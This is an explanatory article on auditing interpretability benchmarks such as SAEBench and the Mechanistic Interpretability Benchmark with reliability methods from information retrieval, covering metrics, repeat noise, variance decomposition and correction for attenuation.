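# How to audit an interpretability benchmark with methods from information retrieval research

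## What interpretability benchmarks measure and why they need testing

Interpretability research tries to explain the behaviour of AI models, chiefly large neural networks, in terms of their internal parts. The field has many competing methods and ranks them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Benchmarks can themselves be noisy or measure the wrong thing. Testing a benchmark, rather than the methods it ranks, is called meta-evaluation, and interpretability researchers have only recently begun to do it. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have built evaluations since the 1950s and have spent decades working out how far to trust them.

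If a new benchmark ranks method A above method B, several conditions must hold before researchers drop B and build on A. Rerunning the scoring or using a different sample of tasks should give the same order. The gap between A and B must exceed the noise. The labels must not favour the methods that helped to produce them, and a change of judge should not reverse the result. Even if all of that holds, the score must still track whether a method gives a truer picture of the model, which is what people wanted. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes how an unreliable benchmark can misdirect research on sparse autoencoders, a popular family of methods. Designers try many small changes and later work builds on whichever variant won, so if the score is unreliable, that effort goes into changes that only look better.

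### A test collection in miniature

Retrieval researchers compare search systems on a test collection. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) lists its classic parts as documents, topics, and relevance judgments. A topic describes what a person wants to find out. For example, Topic 200 of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), the evaluation exercise that has been the field's model since 1992, is a request for documents on how textile imports have affected the US textile industry. Assessors read newspaper articles and mark the relevant ones, and these judgments serve as the answer key. Each system takes the topic and returns a ranked list of articles, which a metric scores against the judgments.

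Suppose assessors grade each article 2 (highly relevant), 1 (partly relevant) or 0 (not relevant), and two systems return the lists below. Suppose also that ranks 6 to 10 contain no relevant articles and that the collection has no other relevant articles. The grades come from a worked example by Sanderson.

| Rank | System A: grade | System B: grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
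| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |

Precision at 10 is the share of the first ten results that are relevant. Both systems found four relevant articles, so both score 0.4.

Average precision also depends on the ranks of the relevant articles. It is calculated by taking the precision at the rank of each relevant article and averaging those values over all the relevant articles in the collection. System A has relevant articles at ranks 1, 2, 3 and 5, which gives (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/5) / 4 = 0.95. System B has them at ranks 1, 3, 4 and 5, which gives (1 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/5) / 4 = 0.80.

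Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, also uses the grades. It divides each grade by the base-2 logarithm of its rank (leaving the grade at rank 1 unchanged), sums the results, and divides the total by that of a perfect ordering. System A scores 4.7 out of a possible 5.1, an nDCG of 0.92, and System B scores 3.6, an nDCG of 0.71.

So the two lists tie on one metric and differ on the other two. Researchers then average each system's scores over the topics in a test collection, often 50, and rank the systems by the average.

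The choice of metric can affect results in ways that are easy to miss. In a TREC experiment that Sanderson recounts, seven groups ran their systems on a 20-gigabyte collection and on a 2-gigabyte subset of it. Precision at 20 was on average 39% higher on the large collection, although the systems were no better. A larger collection holds more relevant documents for each topic, which makes it easier to fill the top 20 with them. When researchers later checked average precision, they found no similar rise.

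An auditor often has to compare two rankings of the same systems, and two statistics do most of the work. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of systems and asks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. With *C* pairs in agreement, *D* in disagreement and *n* systems,

tau = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

Spearman's rho looks instead at how far each system moves. With *d* for the difference between a system's two positions,

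rho = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Tau and rho both equal +1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. These formulas assume no ties. If five systems are ranked 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one set of topics and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another, two of the ten pairs flip, so tau is 0.6 and rho is 0.8. If instead the top system falls to the bottom and the rest keep their order, four pairs flip and tau is 0.2. Rho drops further, to 0, because it squares the differences in rank, which gives one large change a lot of weight.

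In *Test Collection Diagnosis and Treatment*, Soboroff (2010) says a good test collection should have three properties, none of which is specific to search. It should be reusable, meaning that it gives reliable scores to systems that were not used to build it. It should also be diagnostic, so that real differences between systems show up, and it should not be biased toward particular search strategies.

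### Sparse autoencoders and the SAEBench metrics

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, its activation, and reworks that list layer by layer. A single position in the list, a neuron, usually responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to pull those concepts apart. Its encoder turns the activation *x* into a longer list *h* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list: *x̂* = *W*_d*h* + *b*_d. Each entry of *h* is a latent. In the basic design, training minimises

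‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*h*‖₁,

where one term penalises bad reconstruction, the other penalises having many latents active at once, and λ sets the balance. The hope is that each latent will then stand for one thing a person could name, such as French text or legal language.

That formula has no term for meaning. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time, could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly and still reveal nothing about the model. Designers had judged new SAEs mostly by how well they reconstruct activations at a given level of sparsity. *SAEBench* therefore applies eight metrics to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Chanin calls the benchmark the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs.

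Sparse probing uses texts with known labels, such as French or not French. It picks the *k* latents whose average activation differs most between the two groups, trains a simple classifier on those latents alone, and records its accuracy on new texts. High accuracy with *k* = 1 means that a single latent predicts the label well. The default version uses five datasets, and Karvonen and colleagues themselves report that it separates SAE designs poorly because the scores fall in a narrow band. A later addition to the suite, sae-probes, follows *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025). It runs the same test on 113 datasets and uses cross-validation to set the classifier's regularization strength.

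Two further metrics measure how deleting latents affects a classifier. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on deliberately biased data, for example only men from one profession and only women from another, so that it can succeed by using gender. The procedure then finds the latents most associated with gender, sets them to zero, and tests the classifier on balanced data. The score is the share of the accuracy lost to the bias that the deletion recovers. If the biased classifier gets 60% right, one trained on unbiased data gets 90%, and the deletion raises the biased one to 69%, SCR is 9/30, or 0.3.

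Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classifiers, one for each of a group of related classes such as four professions. It deletes the latents that matter most to one classifier and compares the damage to that classifier with the average damage to the others. If the target classifier drops 20 points and the others drop 5 on average, the score is 0.15. SCR and TPP scores both depend on how many latents the evaluator deletes. Karvonen and colleagues focus on 20, whereas Chanin treats 10 as the canonical setting, so two papers can report different quantities as "the SCR score" of the same SAE.

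Automated interpretability uses language models as judges, with no human labels. The default setup draws 1,000 latents at random. For each latent, a language model reads texts that activate it strongly and writes a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict which texts in a new mixture will activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of those predictions.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which began as a separate benchmark, tests whether a method can change one fact about an entity inside the model and leave the others alone. The evaluator runs the model on a prompt about Paris and takes the part of the activation that the method identifies as holding the continent. The evaluator then overwrites that part with the value it takes for Tokyo. The model should now place Paris in Asia, and the cause score is the rate at which such edits succeed. The model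 should still answer French when asked what people in Paris speak, and the isolation score is the rate at which other facts survive. The disentangle score is the average of the two. Chanin's appendix swaps the meanings of "disentangle" and "isolation", but its numbers fit the original usage, since 0.706 for disentangle is the average of 0.676 for cause and 0.736 for isolation.

SAEBench also measures how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation, how often a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role, and how well an SAE helps remove dangerous biological knowledge from the model. Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the metrics into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

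Karvonen and colleagues' main result illustrates the problem. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn coarse and fine concepts together, reconstructed activations slightly worse than rival designs but were much better at keeping concepts apart, by 30–40% on some metrics. These results were for Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, the advantage on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the small model represents professions and demographic groups too weakly for the metric to work. That is plausible, but an unstable metric could produce the same result, and average scores aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

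### Circuits and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

SAEs break activations into pieces. Circuit research tries to identify the parts of a model, and the connections between them, that carry out a given behaviour. A standard example is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A circuit is a proposed set of components and connections that produces this behaviour. To test it, a researcher keeps the circuit running and replaces all activations outside it with those from a counterfactual sentence. The circuit is faithful to the extent that the model still prefers "Mary".

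Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark around such tests. It covers four tasks: the Mary-and-John task, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). It has two public leaderboards and a private test set that entrants never see. For circuits, let *m* be the difference between the model's scores for the original answer and the counterfactual one. Faithfulness is

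*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing)).

If the whole model favours "Mary" by 4 units, a circuit favours it by 3, and a fully disabled model favours neither name, then *f* = 0.75. Since a bigger circuit can recover more, Mueller and colleagues measure *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The area under the resulting curve is larger for circuits that help performance. The area between the curve and the line *f* = 1 measures how far the circuits are from the whole model's behaviour, including its faults, so a smaller area is better.

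The other track tests whether a method can find where the model stores one intermediate quantity. When adding 17 + 25, for example, the model might store the carried 1. If that value is overwritten with the one from 30 + 47, where nothing carries, a model that works this way should answer 32 instead of 42. In this track, Mueller and colleagues found that SAE latents were no better than ordinary neurons. For the variable that stores the answer to easy ARC questions in Gemma-2-2B, a method trained with supervision predicted the model's response to such edits 88% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 82% for a selection of ordinary neurons and 70% for a selection of SAE latents. Results like this could lead researchers away from a technique, so the benchmark's quality matters.

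Rank correlation gives a first estimate of how much such rankings depend on the task. Mueller and colleagues report the distance measure for seven circuit-finding methods, excluding a random control, on Llama-3.1 8B for two multiple-choice tasks, the colour questions and the harder ARC questions. Four of the 21 pairs of methods change order between the tasks, so tau is 0.62, and rho is 0.82. The best and worst methods keep their places, but one method climbs from fourth to second. With only one score per method on each task, we can't tell whether different methods really work better on different tasks or whether the middle of the ranking is mostly noise.

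The organisers of a 2025 competition at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural language models, built it on both of MIB's tracks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combinations of methods did especially well at finding circuits. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that existing SAE benchmarks on real language models are too noisy to show whether a new design is an improvement. In *SynthSAEBench*, they instead generate artificial activations from a known list of features, so that an SAE's output can be checked against that list.

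### How far the analogy with retrieval goes

The parts of a test collection have counterparts in these suites, some closer than others.

| In retrieval | In interpretability | Example | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Task | One of the 113 sae-probes datasets | Closely: scores are averages over either |
| System | Method, or one trained SAE | A Matryoshka SAE | Closely |
| Ranked list of documents | Latent activations, or a circuit | The latents chosen for "French" | Loosely: seldom a ranking |
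| Relevance judgment | Label | "This text is in French" | Partly: the label describes the text, not the model |
| Assessor | Scoring model | The language model that predicts when a latent is active | Partly: most of the metrics have no judge |
| Pool (the documents chosen for judging) | The concepts chosen for labelling | Professions, languages, first letters | Loosely: designers choose them, not the competing methods |

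The main difficulty is in the fourth row, where it is easy to miss. An assessor can read an article about textile imports and decide whether it answers the question. Assessors disagree, sometimes badly. Sanderson describes an early experiment, published in 1956, in which two groups independently judged the results of 98 queries and disagreed widely because one took a more liberal view of relevance. But a third person can reread the article and argue about whether it is relevant.

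Researchers cannot directly observe a language model's true features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) states that without this ground truth, they cannot verify whether an SAE's latents are real features of the model or by-products of the way SAEs reconstruct activations. The labels in SAEBench do not provide that ground truth. A human can confirm that a text is in French, but that does not establish that the model has a "French" feature, or that it has only one. A sparse-probing score therefore depends on an assumption about how the model organises concepts, which careful labelling of the texts cannot test.

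Synthetic data partly solve this problem. The true features in SynthSAEBench are known because the experimenters put them there. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the suite as a lower bound, since an SAE design that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. Success on the suite is weaker evidence, because real models may not be built the same way.

### Reliability and validity

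A score is reliable if repeated measurements give the same answer, and valid if that answer is right. For example, scoring SAEs by their number of latents would give the same result on every run and perfectly separate large SAEs from small ones, but it wouldn't measure whether the latents match anything in the model. Chanin likewise points out that an arbitrary but repeatable function of the latents, used as an SAE metric, would pass every test of noise and discrimination.

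Reliability still comes first in practice, partly because it is easier to test and partly because it limits validity. A standard result in the statistics of examinations is that a score's correlation with true quality cannot exceed the square root of the correlation between two independent scorings. If two independent scorings of the same SAEs correlate at 0.49, the limit is 0.7.

The reliability of an interpretability method is also distinct from the reliability of a benchmark that scores it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, proposes judging interpretability methods on five dimensions, including stability and causal validity. An SAE is stable in their sense if a second training run finds the same features. A benchmark could measure that stability very precisely, or it could give inconsistent scores to a perfectly stable SAE.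 Barez and colleagues also concede that their framework's thresholds for success may lack theoretical grounding and will need calibration against data, which is a task for a meta-evaluation.

Most of the retrieval tests address reliability. Resampling the topics shows whether the ranking of systems stays the same, and significance tests show how many systems a metric can tell apart. Neither requires settling what relevance is, so both should transfer to interpretability fairly easily. The tests that rely on human judgment will need more adaptation.

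Methods from retrieval research seem to have been applied to interpretability benchmarks only in pieces. A 2026 search of preprints found no study that applies the whole retrieval toolkit to one, although a single search can easily miss work that uses other vocabulary. Chanin's audit of SAEBench comes closest. It checks repeat noise, discrimination and agreement with known answers, but it takes those checks from machine learning and cites no research on test collections. For circuits, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) counts how often a faithfulness score puts a pair of circuits in the wrong order, judged by their behaviour on held-out data, and finds such reversals under all three scores it tries. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) simulates a measure much like retrieval's swap rate, which is how often two systems change places on a different half of the tests, but it does so for benchmarks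 of language model capabilities rather than interpretability.

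## Choosing the methods to compare and measuring repeat noise

An auditor first chooses a panel of methods for the benchmark to score, then scores each one several times to measure how much its score varies when the method itself hasn't changed. The ranking becomes unreliable when this noise is too large relative to the differences between methods. Those differences depend on the panel, so a benchmark that ranks one panel almost perfectly may fail on another.

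### How the panel affects the verdict

Groups in TREC submit runs, each containing one system's results for every topic, and some runs come from systems with bugs. Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, used TREC runs to estimate how often a different set of topics would reverse a conclusion about which of two systems is better. They dropped the worst-scoring quarter of the runs to exclude defective ones. A broken system comes last on almost any set of topics, so including it makes a test collection look more stable than it is for comparing working systems.

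In *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on Metric Stability*, Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) kept the weak runs because they only wanted to compare metrics. They warn that including these runs inflates the share of system pairs that differ significantly, since almost every strong system beats almost every very weak one.

Test theory, which comes from educational testing, explains the effect. It treats systems as examinees and topics as exam questions. Bodoff and Li (2007), in *Test theory for assessing IR test collections*, proposed it for retrieval as a complement to experiments that compare results on different subsets of a collection. In the simplest version, let σ²ₘ be the variance between the methods' true average scores, and let σ²ₘₜ be the variance that arises because some methods do unusually well or badly on particular tasks. With *n* tasks, the reliability of the methods'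 average scores is

σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₜ/*n*).

If a task is equally hard for every method, its difficulty doesn't enter the formula, because it doesn't change the methods' ranking. The variance between methods depends on which methods are in the panel. Suppose σ²ₘₜ is 0.02, an invented value.

| Panel | σ²ₘ | Reliability with 5 tasks | Reliability with 113 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different methods | 0.004 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
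| Close variants of one method | 0.0004 | 0.09 | 0.69 |

Both rows have the same benchmark and noise. With 113 tasks, an auditor who tested only the first panel would report a reliability of 0.96, but the reliability for a researcher tuning one method would be 0.69.

A similar drop occurs in retrieval data. In *Using Replicates in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Voorhees randomly split a document collection into parts and scored every run on each part, which gave each system several scores per topic. On the TREC-8 collection with average precision, this method found a significant difference in 90% of all 8,256 pairs of runs, but in only 62% of the 180 pairs in which both runs came from the same research group. Runs from one group are usually variations on one system, so they resemble what a researcher compares when deciding whether a change helped.

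Benchmarks for language models have the same problem. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examines benchmarks on which one language model grades the answers of others. When it compares only ten current frontier models, differences between the models account for 2.8% of the variance in scores on MT-Bench, a popular benchmark of this kind, and 15.7% on Arena-Hard, which its designers built to separate strong models.

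A panel can also be too small to support any conclusion. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimates the reliability of a set of safety evaluations from five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software that wraps a model and manages its work). The estimate is 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. Adding questions would narrow the interval only slightly, because it is wide mostly due to the small number of models.

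An interpretability audit therefore needs at least two panels of methods. One should contain methods that differ greatly, since a benchmark that cannot distinguish them has little use. The other should contain variants with small differences that researchers choose between in practice.

### The panels in the SAEBench audit

Chanin's audit of SAEBench, published in May 2026, follows this plan. It covers six evaluations: the default sparse probing, sae-probes, SCR, TPP, automated interpretability and RAVEL. It leaves out the tests for specific faults because they are not meant to measure overall quality.

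The first panel has four deliberately different SAEs. Two are Matryoshka SAEs, and two use BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text. Each design appears once with an average of 50 active latents per token and once with 100. Chanin trained each SAE on 1.5 billion tokens and saved 28 snapshots during training.

The second panel consists of four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, which learns to reconstruct activations from nested subsets of its latents. The variants differ in one setting, the number of subset sizes drawn at each training step (one, two, three or four). Chanin trained each variant with three random seeds, which makes 12 runs of 300 million tokens each. Both panels use activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B.

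The metrics' apparent agreement depended on the choice of panel. Chanin ranked the SAEs under each metric and computed Spearman's rho for every pair of metrics, excluding metrics whose noise exceeded their signal. The average rho was 0.44 on the mixed panel, where the metrics ranked the SAEs in broadly similar orders, and 0.08 on the Matryoshka panel. Part of that drop may be noise, since the Matryoshka figure comes from a single training seed. Even so, someone who saw only the mixed panel would have assumed that the metrics generally agree.

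Training the 16 SAEs took about 84 hours on an Nvidia H100 AI processor, and evaluating all the snapshots took another 500 to 650 hours. The repeat-noise experiment needed only about 40 hours and $30 of language model calls, so an auditor with a small budget could sensibly start there.

### Scoring the same autoencoder five times

For that experiment, Chanin took one SAE with about 65,000 latents from the public Gemma Scope collection and ran every evaluation on it with five random seeds. Chanin did not reuse stored activations between runs, because that would have made the repeats less independent. The SAE was the same in every run, so any spread in the scores is reseed noise.

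The audit reports this noise as a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation *s* divided by the mean. The last column of the table gives the minimum reliable difference, the smallest gap between two single-seed scores that is unlikely to be due to reseed noise.

| Metric | Coefficient of variation | Mean | *s* | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, *k* = 5 | 0.2% | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
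| RAVEL disentangle | 0.2% | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.5% | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | 1.2% | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL cause | 2.8% | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR top-10 | 4.4% | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR top-500 | 6.2% | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP top-10 | 39% | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The coefficients of variation run from about 0.2% to 39%, but they are a poor guide to which metric is most useful. TPP top-10 has a smaller standard deviation than SCR top-500 or RAVEL cause, but its coefficient is large because its mean is close to zero. Accuracy scores have higher means because a classifier that guesses still gets many answers right, and this lowers their coefficients.

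RAVEL's disentangle score has a standard deviation of only 0.001 across seeds, but it is the average of the cause and isolation scores, whose standard deviations are 0.019 and 0.018. If those two scores varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. The observed value is possible only if they move in almost exactly opposite directions. Some seeds apparently produce edits that succeed more often but also disturb more of the other facts. A researcher who cares about only one of the two scores therefore has a much noisier measurement.

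In automated interpretability, much of the noise comes from the choice of latents. The standard version samples new latents for every seed. When Chanin used the same latents for every seed, the standard deviation on this SAE fell from 0.004 to 0.002. On a smaller Gemma Scope SAE it stayed at 0.003, so fixing the latents doesn't always help.

Changing the random seed only measures the variation that the seed controls. All five runs used the same datasets and the same trained SAE, so reseed noise is a lower limit on the uncertainty in a score.

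### The minimum reliable difference

Suppose a researcher scores two SAEs once each. If each score has noise variance σ², the difference between the scores has variance 2σ² and standard deviation σ√2. If σ were known exactly, noise alone would push the difference beyond 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, only 5% of the time.

In practice the auditor has only *s*, an estimate from five repeats. Such an estimate is rough: the 95% interval for the true σ runs from about 0.6*s* to 2.9*s*. Student's t distribution allows for this. Five repeats leave four degrees of freedom, for which the two-sided 95% value of *t* is 2.776, so

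minimum reliable difference = *t* × *s* × √2 = 2.776 × 1.414 × *s* ≈ 3.93*s*.

For sae-probes with *k* = 5, *s* is 0.002 and the threshold is 0.008. If one SAE scores 0.805 and another 0.800, the gap is too small to show that the first is better. For SCR top-500, *s* is 0.022 and the threshold is 0.086, about a quarter of the SAE's score.

The threshold is more informative than the coefficient of variation because a researcher can compare it with actual gaps between scores. The two Gemma Scope SAEs in the audit, with about 65,000 and 16,000 latents, have average sae-probes scores of 0.800 and 0.806. That gap is below the threshold of 0.008, so one run of each SAE could not establish a difference between them. On SCR top-10 they average 0.174 and 0.287, a gap more than three times the threshold of 0.031. SCR separates the two SAEs easily even though its coefficient of variation is about twenty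 times larger, but this doesn't show that it ranks them in the right order.

Averaging over several seeds lowers the threshold. With *S* seeds for each SAE, the formula in the audit is

*t* × *s* × √(2/*S*), with 2*S* − 2 degrees of freedom for *t*.

For three seeds, *t* is 2.776 and the threshold is 2.27*s*. For five, *t* is 2.306 and the threshold is 1.46*s*. Chanin prints about 1.6*s* and 1.0*s*, which match the formula without its factor of √2. Without that factor, the multipliers are 2.776/√3 = 1.60 and 2.306/√5 = 1.03.

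| Seeds per SAE | Threshold from the formula | Threshold as printed | SCR top-500, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93*s* | 3.93*s* | 0.086 |
| 3 | 2.27*s* | 1.6*s* | 0.050 |
| 5 | 1.46*s* | 1.0*s* | 0.032 |

The mistake matters for borderline results. If two SAEs differ by 0.04 on SCR top-500 with three seeds each, the gap exceeds the printed threshold of 0.035 but not the correct one of 0.050. The audit's single-seed thresholds are correct.

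The formula's degrees of freedom are correct only if the researcher estimates *s* from the scores being compared, pooling both SAEs. An *s* taken from the audit's table is based on only five repeats, so *t* stays at 2.776 and the threshold for five seeds is 1.76*s*.

Reusing a value of *s* from another SAE is also risky. Chanin repeated the experiment on three more SAEs, including one for GPT-2 small and one for Llama-3.1-8B, and describes the standard deviations as varying up to about twofold. That is true of his example, SCR top-10, but the audit's tables contain much larger differences. For SCR top-500, *s* is 0.007 on the Llama SAE and 0.060 on the GPT-2 one. If the true noise were equal, two estimates from five repeats each would rarely differ by more than a factor of three. On the GPT-2 SAE, the single-seed threshold is 0.24, which is larger than the average score of 0.22. An auditor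 should measure *s* for each new kind of SAE, at least for SCR and TPP.

### Separating the design from the training run

A gap above the threshold shows that one trained SAE really outscores another. Researchers usually want to know whether one design beats another, and the gap alone can't show this because the higher-scoring SAE may have had a lucky training run.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI agents. If a model works unusually well with one scaffold, that is useful to a company choosing a combination to deploy, but it is error for someone ranking the models in general. A benchmark's reliability therefore depends on the question and the evaluation design. Similarly, an SAE that turned out well by luck is useful to someone who intends to use it, but the luck is noise for someone choosing how to train the next one.

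The Matryoshka panel can separate the two because each variant has three training runs. Chanin dropped the earliest snapshots, which left nine per run and 108 scores for each metric. (The main text gives ten snapshots, but this analysis uses nine.) The calculation has three parts:

- *V*(variant) is the variance between the four variants' average scores.
- *V*(seed) is the variance between the average scores of a variant's three training runs, averaged over the variants.
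- *V*(snapshot) is the variance between the nine snapshots of one run, averaged over the runs.

Dividing *V*(variant) by the sum of the three gives the variant's share. This share would rarely be zero even if the variants were identical, because four averages of noisy scores differ a little. To see how large it gets by chance, Chanin simulated 5,000 panels of the same shape filled with random noise. The share exceeded 0.05 in about 21% of them, 0.10 in about 2%, and 0.20 in less than 0.1%. The audit therefore treats a share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that a metric distinguishes the variants.

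Only seven of 34 metrics pass, counting settings such as SCR top-10 and SCR top-20 separately. Four come from the basic measurements of reconstruction and activity: mean squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity, and the fraction of latents that are ever active. The other three are sae-probes with *k* = 1, sae-probes with *k* = 5, and RAVEL disentangle. Seven overstates the number of separate signals, since mean squared error and explained variance are nearly the same measurement on different scales.

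The next table shows some of the shares. Its last column is a variance ratio calculated from the shares and does not appear in the audit. The following paragraphs explain why the ratio is needed.

| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Snapshot | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | over 200 |
| sae-probes, *k* = 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 10 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 2.9 |
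| SCR top-20 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.6 |
| Sparse probing, *k* = 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| TPP top-500 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 9 or more |

In the simulated noise, all 108 scores are independent and the training seed has no effect. Real training runs do differ, and these differences affect the variants' averages. If the variants were identical, the variance between their averages should be about a third of the variance between training runs, because each average covers three runs. Three times the variant share divided by the seed share should then be close to 1. This ratio is the F statistic from an analysis of variance, and with four variants and three runs each, it exceeds 4.1 only 5% of the time by chance.

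sae-probes still passes this test comfortably, but RAVEL disentangle does not. Its variant share of 0.25 is above the threshold, but its seed share is just as large, so random variation between training runs could plausibly explain the differences between variants. Its rankings of the variants also agree only weakly across training seeds. The evidence for SCR top-20 is weaker still. Its variant share of 0.15 counts as suggestive under the simulated null, but the variants differ less than we would expect by chance, given how much the training runs vary.

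The test also changes how to interpret TPP top-500. Its variant share is tiny because its scores drift so much during training and the audit counts this drift as snapshot noise. Once the snapshots are averaged, the variants differ consistently. However, the scores get worse as the SAE trains.

Metrics below the bar may still be good, because the four variants might be almost equally good, in which case even a perfect metric would show little difference between them. We cannot rule this out from the panel alone. Reconstruction error ranks the variants identically under all three training seeds, so they differ in some respect, but nobody knows whether that difference affects how well the latents match the model's real features.

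The comparison between the two probing metrics is more informative, because both scored the same 12 trained SAEs. With *k* = 1, the training seed accounts for 71% of the variance in the default sparse probing score and 8% in the sae-probes score. Each run probably learns a somewhat different set of latents, so whether one of them fits a given label is partly luck. That luck averages out much less over the default metric's five datasets than over the 113 in sae-probes. Large differences in overall SAE quality between runs are a less likely explanation, because they should have affected the sae-probes score too.

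The split also shows how an auditor can reduce the noise. If most of it comes from snapshots, averaging over several of them helps without any new training, but if most of it comes from training seeds, only more training runs will help. An auditor can use test theory to estimate the improvement, and Bodoff and Li stress that this is possible before anyone builds the test, for example when deciding between more judges and more queries. The reliability of the three-run averages is 1 − 1/*F*, where *F* is the variance ratio. That gives about 0.90 for sae-probes with *k* = 1 and 0.65 for RAVEL disentangle. With one run per variant, reliability would fall to about 0.75 and 0.39, and RAVEL disentangle would need about 15 runs per variant to reach 0.90. Estimates from four variants are imprecise, but they are good enough to show that a fourth or fifth run would not bring RAVEL disentangle to that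 level.

*Test theory for evaluating reliability of IR test collections* adds item analysis, which identifies the queries that lower a test's reliability so that designers can refine or remove them. An auditor could examine the 113 sae-probes datasets the same way. But removing a dataset just because it disagrees with the others would be a mistake, since it may be the only one that tests a particular ability.

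### Correcting for noise when reliability is low

Noise also weakens correlations. If an auditor finds that two metrics correlate at only 0.3, they may measure different things, or they may measure the same thing badly. The textbook remedy, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of *X* × reliability of *Y*).

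Correcting for reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 raises a correlation of 0.3 to 0.40. Correcting for estimated reliabilities of 0.25 and 0.16 raises it to 1.5, which is impossible for a correlation.

Li and Ni (2026) show in *Measured or Real* that this happens with real data. They studied two scores for how hard an image is for a neural network to learn, each averaged over two training seeds. They used CIFAR-100, a standard set of labelled images in 100 classes. Within each class of about 500 images, they correlated the two scores and applied Spearman's correction. The corrected correlation had an absolute value above 1 in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

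This happens because the correction divides by a number that may be almost zero. When true reliability is low, its estimate can fall just above zero, which makes the correction very large. The estimate can also fall below zero, and then the square root may not exist. Estimating the correlation and the reliabilities from separate seeds does not solve the problem. Li and Ni prove that the expected squared error remains infinite, even among cases where both reliability estimates are positive.

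Their alternative first tests whether each reliability is significantly above zero. If either is not, the procedure returns the uncorrected correlation and flags it. If both are, it divides by upper confidence limits for the reliabilities, which makes the correction smaller and keeps it bounded. In simulations with 50 units, three repeats each, a true correlation of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.2, the procedure left the correlation uncorrected 87% of the time, and its mean squared error was 0.12, the same as with no correction. With 500 units, it left the correlation uncorrected only 12% of the time and reduced the error from 0.11 to 0.05.

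Li and Ni's procedure can be applied by analogy to the Matryoshka panel, with the four variants as units and the three training seeds as repeats, although Li and Ni did not study interpretability benchmarks. SCR top-20 has a variance ratio of 0.7, which gives an estimated reliability of about −0.5, so Spearman's correction would be meaningless. At the procedure's usual 10% level, a metric needs a ratio of at least 2.92 to qualify for correction. RAVEL disentangle is at that limit. The *k* = 1 version of sae-probes passes, but with so few variants the upper confidence limit for its reliability is about 0.98, and dividing by that barely changes the correlation. Since the procedure makes little or no correction on a panel this small, an auditor might as well report the raw correlation together with both reliabilities.

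Two scores can also share noise, which can make them appear to agree more than they do. When the two difficulty scores came from the same training run, their errors correlated at 0.28, so Li and Ni take the scores from different seeds when they estimate the correlation between them. SAE metrics computed on the same trained SAE can have the same problem if the aim is to compare designs, because one lucky run can raise several scores together.

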